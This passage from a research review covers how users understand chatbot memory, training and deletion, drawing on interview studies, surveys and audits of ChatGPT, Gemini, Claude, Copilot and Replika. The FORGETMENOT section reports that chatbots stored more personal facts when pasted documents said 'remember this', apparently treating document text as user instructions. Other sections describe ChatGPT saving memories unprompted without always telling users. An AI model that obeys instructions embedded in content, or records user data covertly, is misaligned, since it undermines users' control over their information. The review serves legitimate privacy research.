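Several people doubted that they had any real control over what the system kept. One said they could delete a memory on the screen but was not convinced that it would leave the company's database. This doubt is reasonable because OpenAI may keep a log of a deleted memory for a while. CJR, a journalism review, also reports that chatbots have sometimes brought up memories that users had deleted.

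For *AI Never Forgets*, Chen, Molina and colleagues (2026) asked 20 ChatGPT users to compare its memory with a person's. Participants thought that ChatGPT never forgets and that its memory is detailed, accurate and free of emotion. Yet most reacted badly when they learned what it had remembered about them, so they evidently had not expected it to remember those particular things. Participants asked for memories that were easier to see and control.

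Shuning Zhang's participants had a lower opinion of the system's accuracy. One complained that old questions about combustion kept turning up in unrelated coursework. Another said that the chatbot kept revising code to meet their first requirement, and that they could stop this only by starting again in a new environment. The second problem could have come from the context alone, without any product memory. A user who sees only the unwanted reply can't easily tell which of the two caused it.

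People who use chatbots for company also restart conversations. *Before Bringing It Up* (2026), which includes interviews with companion chatbot users about memory, treats closing, redirecting or restarting a chat as evidence of how much users expect the chatbot to remember. Someone who closes a painful conversation may expect the chatbot not to mention it next time, but if the product's memory feature is on, the chatbot may still remember it.

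Memory can also make people loyal to a product. In *It Knows Me* (2025), Fisher, of Tulane University, recalls a student in a focus group who preferred ChatGPT to a free alternative that ran the same OpenAI models, because "It knows me." The remark is only an anecdote, but the student's reasoning was sound, since the notes about a user are kept by the product and do not come with the model.

### Where the data goes

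When a chatbot is connected to other services, users have to work out which company receives their information. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Users' Mental Models of Generative AI Chatbot Ecosystems*, interviewed 21 people in the United States, aged 18 to 62, around the time Google renamed its Bard chatbot Gemini. Sixteen took part by video and five in person. Participants used a false identity to go through the steps of booking a New York hotel, once with Gemini and Google Hotels and once with ChatGPT and the travel agency Expedia. They then drew the route they thought their data had taken.

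The 21 participants drew Gemini in four different roles. Four drew it as a key player that collected the details itself and dealt with Google to complete the booking. Another four drew it as a medium through which Google gathered the information and did the work. Four more treated Gemini and Google as the same thing. The remaining nine drew it as an agent that passed their details straight to the hotel service, and they left Google out. All 21 drew ChatGPT as an agent.

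All the participants traced their data from ChatGPT to Expedia but left out OpenAI, which receives whatever people type and keeps the chat logs. Wang and colleagues suggest that the Expedia logo helped participants understand where the search took place. The logo may also have drawn their attention away from OpenAI.

Twenty of the 21 participants had privacy concerns about Gemini, but only five had any about ChatGPT. Wang and colleagues link this difference to participants' simpler and more consistent picture of ChatGPT. Their own results make that explanation doubtful, because nine people drew an agent for both products, and eight of them were concerned about Gemini but only three about ChatGPT, despite having the same mental model of both. A difference between the tasks could also matter, since Gemini appeared to complete the booking itself, whereas ChatGPT sent people to Expedia's site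 to finish. Some participants also distrusted Google because of its past record on privacy or its advertising business.

### Where the theories come from

Li, Kim and Lou (2026), in *Into the black box*, used focus groups to study how laypeople form folk theories about chatbots. They trace these theories to terms such as "machine learning", direct experience with chatbots, and analogies to familiar objects. People then use the theories to decide how to deal with the chatbot.

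Each of these sources can mislead. Someone who hears "machine learning" may reasonably assume the machine learns while they use it. The woman who saw the chatbot's replies improve wrongly concluded from that experience that she had a personal model. Analogies depend on what a person already knows. One of Wang's participants felt he understood what happened when he accepted cookies on a website, but he could not apply that knowledge to Gemini, which he called a black box.

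Focus groups work well for observing how people build explanations together, but less well for finding out what each person believed beforehand, because someone with no theory can adopt one from another participant.

### Whom users blame

How people explain a chatbot's bad behaviour affects whom they hold responsible. In *The Siren Song of LLMs*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 34 users about "dark patterns", which the researchers define as manipulative or deceptive ways a chatbot steers people. All the users were under 30, and most lived in the United States. Each participant read 11 scripted scenarios over Zoom, compared a manipulative reply with a neutral one, and said who was responsible for any manipulation they saw.

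Participants blamed the company if they thought it had built the behaviour deliberately or allowed it for its own benefit. Others blamed the model, attributing the behaviour to its bias or its nature. A smaller number blamed users for trusting the chatbot too readily. In a scenario where the chatbot posed as a licensed mental health counsellor, 22 people held the company responsible, eight the model and two the user. When it produced academic references that looked invented, 11 blamed the company, 13 the model and two the user. One participant suspected a technical fault and hesitated to blame anyone.

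The distinction between company and model is less clear than these answers suggest. A company chooses the training data, tests the model and decides to release it, so a bias in the weights may still be the company's responsibility. A user who blames only the model may not think of complaining to the company.

The study does not show that the explanation comes first. The scenarios differed in many ways besides the likely cause of the behaviour, and a person who already distrusts a company may choose an explanation that puts it at fault. The interviewers also mentioned the company, the model and the user as possible answers, which may have discouraged participants from thinking of others.

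### The beliefs side by side

The table groups the main beliefs from these interviews by subject: learning, memory, cross-user influence and change. The last column lists things participants did or wanted to do, most of which only one or two people mentioned.

| Subject | Belief | What is right | What is wrong | What it leads people to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning | My chats train the model | Developers may train later models on stored chats | Chatting does not change the weights | Paste a private document in small pieces |
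| Learning | My input only tells the company how good a reply was | Developers do use ratings and reactions | The conversation itself may also go into training | Dismiss the risk of memorisation |
| Learning | The model becomes my own | Context and product memory adapt replies to one user | ChatGPT users share the same weights | Refuse to share an account |
| Memory | It remembers only this conversation | This holds for context, and for products without memory | Product memory and chat logs outlast the conversation | Open a new chat to reset the system |
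| Memory | Memories become part of the training data | The same chat can feed both memory and training | Product memory sits outside the weights | Worry that any remembered detail could reach strangers |
| Memory | It writes its own summary of me | ChatGPT's memory works roughly like this | The summary is not the only record, because logs remain | Remove identifying details before typing |
| Memory | It never forgets | Notes and logs can last for a long time | The software revises and omits details, and users can delete some of them | Ask for more visibility and control |
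| Cross-user influence | Other people may receive what I wrote | A later model may reproduce memorised passages | A chat cannot pass into a stranger's chat through fixed weights | Keep unpublished fiction and research to themselves |
| Change | Strange input can damage the chatbot | Bad training data can make a later model worse | One person's chats have a tiny effect on a shared model | Want to keep test conversations out of training |

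Interviewers have asked very little about how chatbots change. The table's only entry on this is based on a remark by one of Zhiping Zhang's participants, who liked to test ChatGPT with "all kinds of wild things". He hoped that opting out would keep those chats out of the training data, because he thought they would otherwise make the AI "go insane". His interviewers had asked how input improves the system, but not why a chatbot might suddenly become worse. Shuning Zhang's interview questions cover updates to a chatbot's memory of a user, but not new models, rewritten system prompts or changes in tone. Shi's participants explained undesirable replies, but each scenario showed a single exchange, so they could not compare it with earlier behaviour.

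The interviews reveal little about what people think when a chatbot they have used for months becomes curt or starts refusing requests. Users might suspect a new model, a hidden rule, a cost-cutting measure or something they said the day before, but researchers would have to ask them to find out.

### What 20 people can and cannot show

Small interview studies are good for finding the range of beliefs. If one person in ten held a particular theory, a random sample of 19 would have an 86 per cent chance of including at least one person who held it. For a theory held by one person in twenty, the chance would be 62 per cent. Zhiping Zhang and colleagues stopped recruiting when further interviews taught them nothing new, which is some evidence that they had found the main theories among people like their participants.

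The same numbers are poor evidence of how common a belief is. Eight of the 19 participants, or 42 per cent, thought ChatGPT was a super searcher. They were not a random sample, and even if they had been, the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about 20 to 67 per cent. *Before Bringing It Up* warns readers not to treat its themes as estimates of prevalence. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* is less careful and states, citing earlier research, that most users assume a sensitive disclosure stays within one chat session. None of the interviews described here could support a claim about most users, which would need survey evidence.

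Everyone in Shuning Zhang's study was under 28, and everyone in Shi's was under 30. Shuning Zhang and colleagues also acknowledge that their participants were better educated than the general public. Older people, people with less schooling and occasional users may have other theories, or none. Wang's participants covered a much wider range of ages and occupations, but there were only 21 of them.

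Recruitment can also exclude people who have no theory of how chatbots work. In Zhiping Zhang's pilot interviews, people with little experience of chatbots had little to say, so the researchers mostly chose people who used one every week. Shi and colleagues required at least five uses in the past month for a similar reason. This makes the interviews more informative but exaggerates how often people have a worked-out explanation. Very private people may be missing too. One person who qualified for Zhiping Zhang's study withdrew over concerns about sharing sensitive data.

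When interviewers ask people how chatbots work, as when they ask about computer viruses, people may form a theory in response to the question. One woman in Zhiping Zhang's study described computing power sending something to the model, then added, "I never thought about that before." She still had to produce a drawing, which the researchers classified as an example of the magic model. Wang and colleagues noticed that when they asked participants how the system worked, participants looked for cues on the screen. One participant kept saying he was guessing as he described where his data went.

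Before asking how memory worked, Shuning Zhang's interviewers described retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a technique in which software looks up stored text and adds it to the model's context, and checked that participants had understood. The consent form had also explained that this kind of memory keeps users' preferences and personal information for future conversations. Participants who then described memory as a separate store of extracted facts may have been repeating part of the explanation. The answers that memory was a form of training, or that it ended with the conversation, are better evidence of what participants already believed, because they gave those answers despite the explanation.

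A theory made up during an interview may still matter, since people also have to improvise when a chatbot surprises them at home, but it may not last. Kempton's informant Bill had forgotten one of his ideas about thermostats seven months later, and none of these chatbot studies reports re-interviewing its participants to see whether their explanations had changed.

Researchers can avoid the interviewer's influence by studying chat logs instead. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) examines logs for messages that assume the model can recall an earlier session. One user asked it to repeat a system message from a previous conversation. Another insisted they had already supplied a script, and a third resumed a physics discussion that had ended when a laptop died. The researchers excluded users who mentioned an old conversation but pasted in the relevant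 text, because they apparently knew the model needed it.

These messages show that some people, without prompting from a researcher, expect a chatbot to remember earlier sessions, but they don't show why. The person with the dead laptop may have believed that the model remembered every user or that the product had saved the chat, or may have carried on talking without thinking about memory.

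## Surveys of what the public knows

A survey can show how common a belief is if it has a suitable sample and questions that everyone understands the same way. Only two of the surveys described here tested the knowledge of adults in general, including people who don't use chatbots, and one of them comes from a company that sells privacy products. The academic surveys concentrated on people who use chatbots.

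### How Americans think a chatbot works

In August 2025 the Searchlight Institute and Tavern Research polled 2,301 American adults and weighted the answers to match the national population. Their report dealt mainly with attitudes to AI, but they released the data, which Mishra (2026) analysed in *How do people think AI works?* About 30 per cent of respondents used chatbots at least sometimes, and 42 per cent had never used one.

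Eighty-six per cent of respondents knew that a chatbot writes and answers questions with text. Only a few thought that it mainly plays video games, controls robots or manages spreadsheets.

Fewer respondents knew how AI systems learned to write. Thirty-nine per cent chose the answer Mishra counts as most accurate, that the AI read huge amounts of text from books, websites and articles. Another 33 per cent thought programmers had written rules for it, and 23 per cent thought people had typed in answers to millions of questions. College graduates and frequent users did better than other respondents. Older people tended to choose the answer about programmers' rules.

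The pollsters also asked what the AI is doing when it answers a question. Forty-five per cent said it was looking up the exact answer in a database, and 28 per cent said it was using learned patterns to guess which words should come next. Another 21 per cent said it was following a script of prewritten responses, and 6 per cent thought a human in the background wrote each answer.

Regular users did no better on this question, with 27 per cent choosing the next-word answer and 44 per cent the database. The poll's margin of error is 3.2 percentage points for the whole sample and larger for any subgroup, so a one-point difference is too small to be meaningful. One possible reason is that people can read about training in the news, but using a chatbot doesn't show them how it composes a reply. Text appears on the screen in much the same way whether the software has looked it up or predicted it.

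The four answers add up to 100 per cent, so respondents apparently had no "don't know" option. If everyone had picked at random, each answer would have received about 25 per cent, which is close to the correct answer's score. But they can't all have been guessing at random, because far more people chose the database than the hidden human. Some probably believed in the database before the poll, and others may have found it the most plausible item on the list. The belief also appeared in the interviews, where eight of Zhiping Zhang's 19 participants pictured a "super searcher".

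### Checking the answer key

Mishra marks the next-word answer as correct and the other three as wrong. This is fair for a question about a language model, but the pollsters asked about a tool like ChatGPT, and the model is only one part of that product.

ChatGPT gained web search in October 2024, ten months before the poll. According to a guide from Monmouth University, it searches automatically depending on what the user asks, and users can also turn search on themselves. If someone asks for last night's football score, ChatGPT both searches the web and predicts the next words, but respondents could choose only one answer.

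Search engines make the distinction even harder to see, because many people meet AI-written answers on the page where they look things up. Pew Research Center surveyed 5,153 American adults in the same month as the Searchlight poll, and 65 per cent said they at least sometimes came across AI summaries in search results. Pew's *A majority of Americans say they read AI summaries* (2026) reports that 60 per cent said in February 2026 that they read such summaries.

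The word "exact" still makes the database answer wrong. A chatbot that searches the web does not retrieve a finished answer, and it can misreport a page it has just fetched. The Market Research Society's *Inaccuracies of Generative AI based Search tools for extracting data* (2025) describes an experiment in which most of the models tested failed to answer a question about UK statistics accurately. It warns against trusting chatbots blindly, even when other software supplies them with information.

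Mishra reasonably worries that people who imagine a database will trust chatbots too much. Some of the 45 per cent may think that a chatbot copies out verified facts, but others may have noticed that ChatGPT searches the web and chosen the only answer that mentioned looking anything up. Regular users have had the most opportunity to notice these searches, which could help explain why they scored no higher than everyone else.

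Some of the other wrong answers also describe part of the system. Developers tune models on sample answers written by people, which resembles the answer 23 per cent gave when asked how AI learned to write. Companies also write rules for the chatbot in the system prompt, and a filter may replace a reply with a fixed message. These wrong answers describe the whole process poorly, and Mishra is right to prefer the answer about reading text. But a question that allows only one answer partly measures which part of the system respondents thought of.

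Another question asked what "hallucination", the usual term for a chatbot making things up, means. Fifty-one per cent of respondents chose the correct meaning, while 21 per cent thought it meant the AI was creating images in its mind and 18 per cent thought it meant the AI was overwhelmed by too many questions. Because the question tested vocabulary, it doesn't establish Mishra's conclusion that half the public doesn't know AI can invent things. A person who has caught a chatbot inventing a book may never have heard the word. It would be better to ask whether a chatbot could invent a book.

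### What people expect from opting out and deleting

Someone can use a chatbot sensibly without knowing how it predicts words, but misunderstanding a privacy setting can directly affect what they type. *Hoovered up as a data point* (Malki, Polamarasetty and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 211 people in the UK who used a chatbot at least monthly. The researchers recruited participants through Prolific without mentioning privacy. About 70 per cent had a degree, and nearly all had used ChatGPT.

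The researchers designed mock-up screens for an imaginary chatbot called ConvoGenie, basing them on ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot. They left out real company names so that participants' opinions of a company would not influence their answers. They then asked what would happen if participants turned off a switch labelled "Chat history and training", deleted all their chats, or deleted their account.

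Fifty-four per cent correctly said that the switch would stop the company from using their data to train future models but would not remove the patterns a model had already learned. Thirty-six per cent expected the company to remove those patterns as well. The remaining 10 per cent thought the company would keep training on their data.

The 36 per cent expected unlearning, which no company can yet do reliably. This mistake matters most to people who have already typed something they regret, because they may think opting out now will make up for not having done so earlier. Malki and colleagues asked what participants expected, so the 10 per cent may have understood the setting but expected the company to ignore it. Fourteen participants expressed cynicism or distrust in their written comments, including one who assumed they had no protection "other than safety in numbers".

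Participants were almost evenly divided over deletion. The table shows when they expected the model to lose the patterns it had learned from their data.

| Expected removal of learned patterns | After deleting all chats | After deleting the account |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 31.8% | 33.1% |
| Within days | 11.4% | 12.8% |
| Within weeks, months or years | 9.4% | 8.1% |
| Never | 47.4% | 46.0% |

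Malki and colleagues treat the belief in early removal as a mistake, and it is one for any model that has already trained on the chats. But "never" is not entirely right either, because companies replace their models, and a new model trained from scratch without the deleted chats would not contain patterns learned from them. A participant who chose "within years" may have been thinking of this. The question also assumes that the model had trained on the person's chats, which may not have happened.

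Participants were also too optimistic about the deletion of stored copies. Seventy-six per cent expected their chat history to be permanently erased as soon as they deleted it, and another 12 per cent expected this within days. OpenAI allows itself up to 30 days, with exceptions.

Only 15 of the 211 participants (7 per cent) had opted out of training. Sixty-six (31 per cent) had deleted their chat history, the most common of the eight protective steps listed.

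Not knowing about the option explains only part of the low opt-out rate. Only 29 per cent of participants knew they could opt out, and about three-quarters of them had not done so. Training was also the least worrying of the survey's ten privacy scenarios, with 74 per cent of participants unconcerned or only a little concerned about it. Malki and colleagues suspect that many people took "training" to mean improving the app generally and did not realise that a model might memorise what they typed. If so, telling people how to opt out may have little effect unless they also learn what opting out prevents.

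The survey's participants were well educated and were not a random sample of chatbot users. Even with a random sample of the same size, the 54 per cent figure would have a margin of error of about seven points. The survey shows that mistakes about deletion are common even among well-educated people, but it does not give a reliable figure for the UK.

### Why estimates of the same knowledge differ

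Estimates of how many British chatbot users know about training on chats range from 36 to 99 per cent, depending on the question. The lowest comes from *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (Grosse and Ebert, 2025), which screened 3,270 adults on Prolific in June and July 2024. The sample matched the UK population in age, gender and ethnicity. About 36 per cent of them used a chatbot at least once a week, and 906 of these weekly users gave usable answers to the main questionnaire. The findings about knowledge come only from those 906 people.

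| Survey | What people had to answer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Grosse and Ebert | Does the company use your inputs to build a better version of the chatbot? | 36% yes, 10% no, 54% don't know |
| Malki and colleagues | Had you ever thought about a company training its models on a user's chats? | 76% yes |
| Malki and colleagues | Is that scenario possible? | 99% yes |
| Grosse and Ebert | Can you opt out of this use? | 14% yes, 9% no, 76% don't know |
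| Malki and colleagues | Which of four listed features, including the training opt-out, did you know about? | 29% selected the opt-out |

The first two rows measure different things, though they look similar. Malki and colleagues describe their 76 per cent as people who were aware that companies might train on their data, but a person could say yes to their question after having once wondered whether some company might do so. To say yes to Grosse and Ebert, a person had to make a claim about what their own chatbot's company does. Someone who had wondered but never found out would count as aware in Malki and colleagues' survey and as a "don't know" in Grosse and Ebert's.

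The "don't know" option seems to account for much of the gap. Among Grosse and Ebert's respondents who did not choose it, 77 per cent said yes, almost the same as Malki's figure. The close match is partly luck, because people who are unsure would not necessarily divide in the same way if they had to choose. Still, the comparison shows that the result depends strongly on whether people can say they don't know.

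The order of the questions may also have affected the answers. Malki's participants read a definition of model training and answered several questions about opting out before they reached the training scenario. The researchers asked what participants had thought about before the survey, but people can't always tell whether an idea first occurred to them before the survey or during it.

Timing could also explain the difference. Grosse and Ebert questioned people in mid-2024, and if Malki and colleagues did so later, more people may have heard about training by then. Both teams recruited British users through Prolific, and about 70 per cent of each sample had a degree, so the samples are fairly similar. Grosse and Ebert's participants used chatbots more often, which makes it harder to attribute their lower score to inexperience.

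Wording also made a difference within Malki's survey. Of the 211 participants, 98 per cent thought information could remain in a model after somebody deletes the original, yet 43 per cent had just said that deleting their chats would remove the learned patterns within days. At least 41 per cent must have given both answers. The two are not strictly contradictory, since someone may accept that a thing can happen without expecting it to happen to them. Depending on which question they chose, a journalist could still report either that nearly everyone understands the problem or that almost half don't.

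Grosse and Ebert's question is the better test of what users know, but its answer key also has a weakness. A "no" is correct for someone who has opted out, and may be correct for someone with a business account, since OpenAI does not train on data from those accounts by default. Of the 906 respondents, 601 used chatbots at work. Some of the 10 per cent who said no may therefore have been right. The safest reading is that about a third of weekly users believed that companies train on their inputs and more than half weren't sure.

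The large share of "don't know" answers also casts doubt on the Searchlight result. More than half of the weekly users Grosse and Ebert surveyed were unsure about a simpler question than how a chatbot composes its replies. Many of Searchlight's respondents had never used a chatbot, so some of the 45 per cent who chose the database probably had no view but had to pick an answer.

### Feeling informed and feeling worried

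Other surveys measure how informed people feel rather than what they know. In *From Awareness to Practice*, Gumusel, Yan and Otenen (2026) surveyed 267 chatbot users in the United States, recruited through LinkedIn, X, Reddit, friends and colleagues. Participants rated their agreement with statements such as "I feel well-informed about privacy measures and data handling practices" on a five-point scale. The researchers report low awareness of privacy policies and moderate concern about how companies handle data. Men, frequent users and people with moderate technical experience reported slightly more awareness.

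These ratings don't measure whether people's beliefs are correct. Someone who is sure that deleting a chat wipes it from the model may feel very well informed, while someone who has read OpenAI's help pages carefully may feel less informed after finding the exceptions. Asking the same people to rate their knowledge and then take a test like Malki's would help identify confident mistakes, which are harder to correct than admitted ignorance.

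Tran, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, asked 300 American ChatGPT users what they considered an acceptable use of their chats. Eighty-two per cent rated conversations with chatbots as sensitive or highly sensitive. On average they doubted that their conversations would stay private, but 47 per cent had discussed health with ChatGPT and 35 per cent their finances.

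That doubt could come from a correct belief, such as that staff can open some chats, or a mistaken one, such as that the model passes secrets to the next person who asks. Users with either belief would give the same rating, although those with the correct one might sensibly look for a different account type.

Each participant also judged 30 short scenarios in which somebody received their ChatGPT conversations. Tran and colleagues varied who received them, where, for what purpose and under what safeguards. Asking for consent, anonymising the data and removing personal details made the sharing more acceptable. The purpose, which ranged from training AI models to personalising advertisements, had no detectable effect.

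This seems to conflict with Malki's survey, in which people worried much less about training than about advertising based on their health. The different scenarios may explain this. Tran's participants had to imagine their conversations going to an outside organisation, such as an insurer or a government agency, and may have objected to that whatever the purpose. In Malki's training scenario, the company used chats it already held. The same person could therefore worry little about training in one survey and oppose it in the other without changing their mind.

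DuckDuckGo's 2026 survey of 1,944 American adults also covers awareness of training, but its results are hard to use. The company promotes its own private chatbot service at the end of the report. PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site, noticed that the report describes the same finding in two ways, and had to infer which one the questionnaire had measured. Wording can move a result from 36 to 76 per cent, so a figure for awareness means little without the exact question.

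### Whether a chatbot tells one user about another

No pollster appears to have asked a representative sample whether they think a chatbot learns things from one person and then tells them to another, so nobody knows how common this belief is.

Grosse and Ebert came closest to asking whether people believe a chatbot learns from its users. They asked the weekly chatbot users in their survey who could see the information they shared with a chatbot, and the possible answers included other users of the same chatbot and potentially everyone on the internet. Their paper gives no figures for this question. Even with figures, the answers would not show whether people believe the model learns, because someone could choose "other users" after hearing about a bug or a shared link.

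Malki's participants considered a scenario in which someone with advanced technical knowledge forces a chatbot to reveal other users' personal data and chat history. Sixty-eight per cent thought this was possible, but only 27 per cent had thought about anything like it before. Because the scenario involves a deliberate attack, these answers are little evidence of whether people expect a leak in ordinary use.

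A good survey question would specify how information might pass from one user to another, and when. Pollsters could ask whether something a person types today might appear in a stranger's ordinary chat tomorrow because the chatbot had learned it. For ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, "yes" would be wrong. They could then ask the same about a new model released next year, for which "yes" would be partly right. A single question about whether chatbots share what they learn would combine the two beliefs and count some well-informed people as mistaken.

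The questions described here also did not cover whether a chatbot can recall an earlier conversation, or what respondents would suspect if its answers suddenly became worse.

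## Audits of what chatbots store and forget

ChatGPT users can ask OpenAI for a copy of their data, and until sometime in 2026 the copy included the notes the memory feature had saved about them. Researchers have collected these files from volunteers to compare users' beliefs about ChatGPT's memory with a record of what ChatGPT did.

In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) analysed ChatGPT histories donated by 80 people, mostly in Europe and the United States, whom they recruited through Prolific. The participants obtained their histories under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law. Each had at least 100 conversations and 90 days of active use.

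When ChatGPT saves a memory, the file records that the model used a tool called "bio". Dash and colleagues searched for these records and matched each one to the user's message immediately before it. They found 2,050 memory entries from 1,058 conversations, belonging to 65 of the 80 participants.

### Who decides what ChatGPT remembers

Dash and colleagues searched the message before each entry for words such as "remember", "save", "store" and "forget" to find out who had prompted the entry. Only 84 messages (4 per cent) contained one. The researchers concluded that ChatGPT had created the other 96 per cent of entries without being asked.

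A word search can miss requests, for example if someone asked ChatGPT two messages earlier to keep track of something. The paper's listed search terms are also all English, although 30 of the 65 people with memories wrote mainly in other languages. But *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (September 2026) reached almost the same result with a more thorough search. It covers 7,051 memory entries from 766 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. Its search included Portuguese, Hindi and Urdu phrases and allowed for typing errors, and still counted 95.36 per cent of the entries as automatic.

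Garimella's *What does ChatGPT remember about you?* puts the figure at 99.4 per cent, after using OpenAI's GPT-5 to label 12,112 entries. This is probably not independent confirmation, because the entries also came from 766 users and appear to be from the same donated files. The September study may have a lower total because it grouped entries by conversation.

People who thought ChatGPT remembered only what they told it to remember were therefore wrong about its saved memories. OpenAI's help page may have given them that idea, since it told users they were in control and could teach ChatGPT something just by saying it. The same page also said that ChatGPT might save useful details without being asked. When the September study's researchers tried the feature themselves, ChatGPT did not always notify them that it had saved something.

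### What the entries contain

Dash and colleagues used another OpenAI model, GPT-4o, to classify the entries. It labelled 28 per cent of them as containing personal data, as the GDPR defines it, and 7 per cent as containing "special category" data, the law's term for especially sensitive information such as health or religion. CJR's *Your Chatbot's Memory of You Can Shape the Information You See* (2026) mistakenly reports that 28 per cent of entries contained sensitive data.

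The 28 per cent figure is a rough estimate. In a check of 100 entries, the model's labels matched the human annotators' 74 per cent of the time, while the two annotators agreed 88 per cent of the time. The legal definition covers any information about an identifiable person, which arguably includes every entry in a named user's account.

The model also found psychological information in 52 per cent of the entries, such as what the user felt, wanted, intended, believed, knew or perceived. Of these entries, 73 per cent recorded a desire, a category that includes ordinary preferences and goals. Not all of this information was inferred. An entry stating that somebody wants to work on self-regulation, for example, may repeat what that person typed.

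*Vulnerabilities in Personalization* used the model Llama 3.3 to check 179,057 conversations from 1,057 users, as well as the stored memories, for personal health information. The model identified it in 21.31 per cent of the conversations and 41.11 per cent of the memory entries.

The figure for memories is doubtful. The same model scored 81.69 per cent of the entries as "no risk", which its instructions reserved for text without personal health data, so by that measure at most 18.31 per cent contained any. Most of the supposed health entries fell into a category for age, gender and occupation, which the researchers had intended for background to a medical question. The model may have applied it to any entry that mentioned someone's age or job. The researchers also instructed the model to assume that people who mentioned a symptom or a drug were talking about themselves unless they said otherwise,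 so it may have misread questions from carers and students.

The paper argues that memory disproportionately keeps high-risk medical details, but its numbers don't support this. The share scored as high or extreme risk was almost the same for conversations (3.62 per cent) and memory entries (3.63 per cent). Symptoms were the main subject of 16 per cent of health-related conversations but only 4 per cent of health-related memories. The examples support a narrower worry, that ChatGPT can record a passing complaint as if it were lasting. One entry, which the researchers altered to protect the user, records that the person "experiences a persistent dry cough".

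Garimella found that about 65 per cent of entries contained nothing more sensitive than a preference, a project or a working style. Only 84 entries (0.7 per cent) were highly sensitive, but they included lists of psychiatric drugs with doses and a database password from a student's homework. Another 703 entries, from 205 of the 766 users, identified someone other than the user, such as a child, a former partner or a colleague. Like the sister with epilepsy mentioned earlier, these people have no way to see or delete what ChatGPT has stored about them. Garimella describes the analysis as a first pass that took a few hours and may contain mistakes.

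### How closely the entries match what people said

Dash and colleagues report that 84 per cent of the memories are "directly grounded in user context". This figure is the average share of words in each entry that also appeared in the user's history, so it measures shared wording rather than accuracy. Common words count towards the share, and a long history will contain most of them.

The history also included earlier memories, which ChatGPT had written itself, so a mistake in one entry could make a later entry with the same mistake look well grounded. When the researchers compared each entry only with the message that had triggered it, the average overlap fell to 47 per cent.

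In a separate test that is more informative about accuracy, GPT-4o checked whether each entry followed from the user's history. It rated 77 per cent as directly stated or paraphrased, 14 per cent as logically inferred, 5 per cent as weakly supported and 4 per cent as unsupported. After one participant asked for "bands like Nirvana", ChatGPT recorded that the user likes Nirvana, a reasonable guess that the participant had not stated. Some of the unsupported entries came from uploaded files that GPT-4o was not given, so they may have been correct.

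Even a stored entry that matches the conversation can be wrong about the user, who may have been writing fiction or asking for a friend. The researchers did not ask participants whether the entries about them were true.

All these files predate the memory system that OpenAI introduced in June 2026. The health study's data end in February 2026, and Dash and colleagues had published by April. The files also contain only saved memories, so they leave out anything that ChatGPT's background process had gathered from paying users' chats since April 2025. Repeating the work on the new system would be difficult because, according to the health study, OpenAI's data export no longer appears to include memory entries. The older results may still describe accounts whose owners have switched back to saved memories, where that option is available.

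### Stored out of sight

A company can leave stored data out of an exported file. For *FORGETMENOT*, Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026) instead tested five products from the outside in June and July 2026: ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Microsoft's Copilot and the companion chatbot Replika. They invented two people with 83 personal attributes each, from diet to criminal record. Software then chatted as these people through free accounts and mentioned the facts during ordinary tasks such as drafting emails. It did not ask the chatbots to remember anything. The researchers chose unusual details that the chatbots were unlikely to guess.

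They then deleted the chats but left product memory in place. They checked which facts appeared on the memory page that users can see, and asked the chatbot about each fact. They then deleted the memories as well, waited 48 hours and asked again. In the table, the first two columns of figures count facts and the last two count answers, because the researchers repeated their questions and a chatbot might reveal a fact on one attempt but not another.

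| Product | Facts on the memory page | Facts the chatbot revealed when asked | Answers revealing the fact, memory kept | Answers revealing the fact, memory deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 39.8% | 71.1% | 35.0% | 26.7% |
| Gemini | 0% | 30.1% | 10.3% | 0.0% |
| Copilot | 0% | 34.9% | 24.8% | 23.8% |
| Claude | 25.3% | 25.3% | 10.1% | 0.6% |
| Replika | 38.6% | 48.2% | about 26% | 13.4% |

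Claude's memory page showed as many facts as Claude recalled in its answers. In the other four products, users who relied on the page would have underestimated what the chatbot could recall. Asking "What do you remember about me?" was also unreliable, because ChatGPT gave only 31.3 per cent of the facts when asked general questions like this.

Jarin and colleagues attribute the difference to internal memory that users can't see, but the chatbots may still have been drawing on chats that were not yet fully deleted. Gemini's results fit this second explanation. Its option to delete memories was unavailable, so the researchers could only repeat the steps they had used to delete its chats, yet its answers revealed facts 10.3 per cent of the time before the repeat and revealed none afterwards.

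The researchers also tested accounts in which the invented users pasted in documents containing phrases such as "remember this" and then asked for help with the text. Copilot stored 65.1 per cent of the facts in these accounts, compared with 39.8 per cent in the ordinary accounts, and Claude stored 47.0 per cent, compared with 31.3, counting facts found by any method. Claude kept no names, email addresses or phone numbers from the ordinary chats, but kept some from the pasted documents. The chatbots may have treated words in a document as instructions from the user. But the documents also put many facts into one message, which may explain part of the increase.

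### What remained after deletion

Two days after researchers deleted both the chats and the saved memories, ChatGPT still revealed personal facts in more than a quarter of its answers, including a chronic bowel disease, drug use and estrangement from parents. Replika continued to reveal information about mental health and self-harm.

These results are good evidence that deletion did not take full effect within two days, but they don't show that the companies kept the information permanently. OpenAI allows itself up to 30 days for some deletions, so a test after five weeks would have been a better check.

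The ChatGPT accounts in the audit may also have changed memory systems partway through, because OpenAI had planned to bring its new system to free accounts in the weeks after 4 June. The researchers used the "delete all" button for saved memories, which may not have cleared a summary that the new system made from the chats. This would explain why facts came back, although a user who pressed the same button would also have expected them to be gone.

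Copilot's results are harder to explain. Deleting its memory made almost no difference in the ordinary accounts, but in the accounts with pasted documents, the share of answers that revealed a fact fell from 33.3 to 1.9 per cent. Deletion may have failed or been slow in some accounts, and with only two invented people, one faulty account could greatly change the average.

Jarin and colleagues conclude that all five products revealed information after deletion. Claude, in the ordinary accounts, did so in response to 0.6 per cent of direct questions and 0.3 per cent of questions designed to elicit the information. The model that judged the answers was wrong in about 1 per cent of the validation sample, so Claude's true rates may be zero. Correct guesses could also have raised the figures for every product, because a chatbot can guess somebody's marital status far more easily than a rare disease.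 Asking the same questions in new accounts would show how often chatbots guess correctly.

### Reports that deleted memories came back

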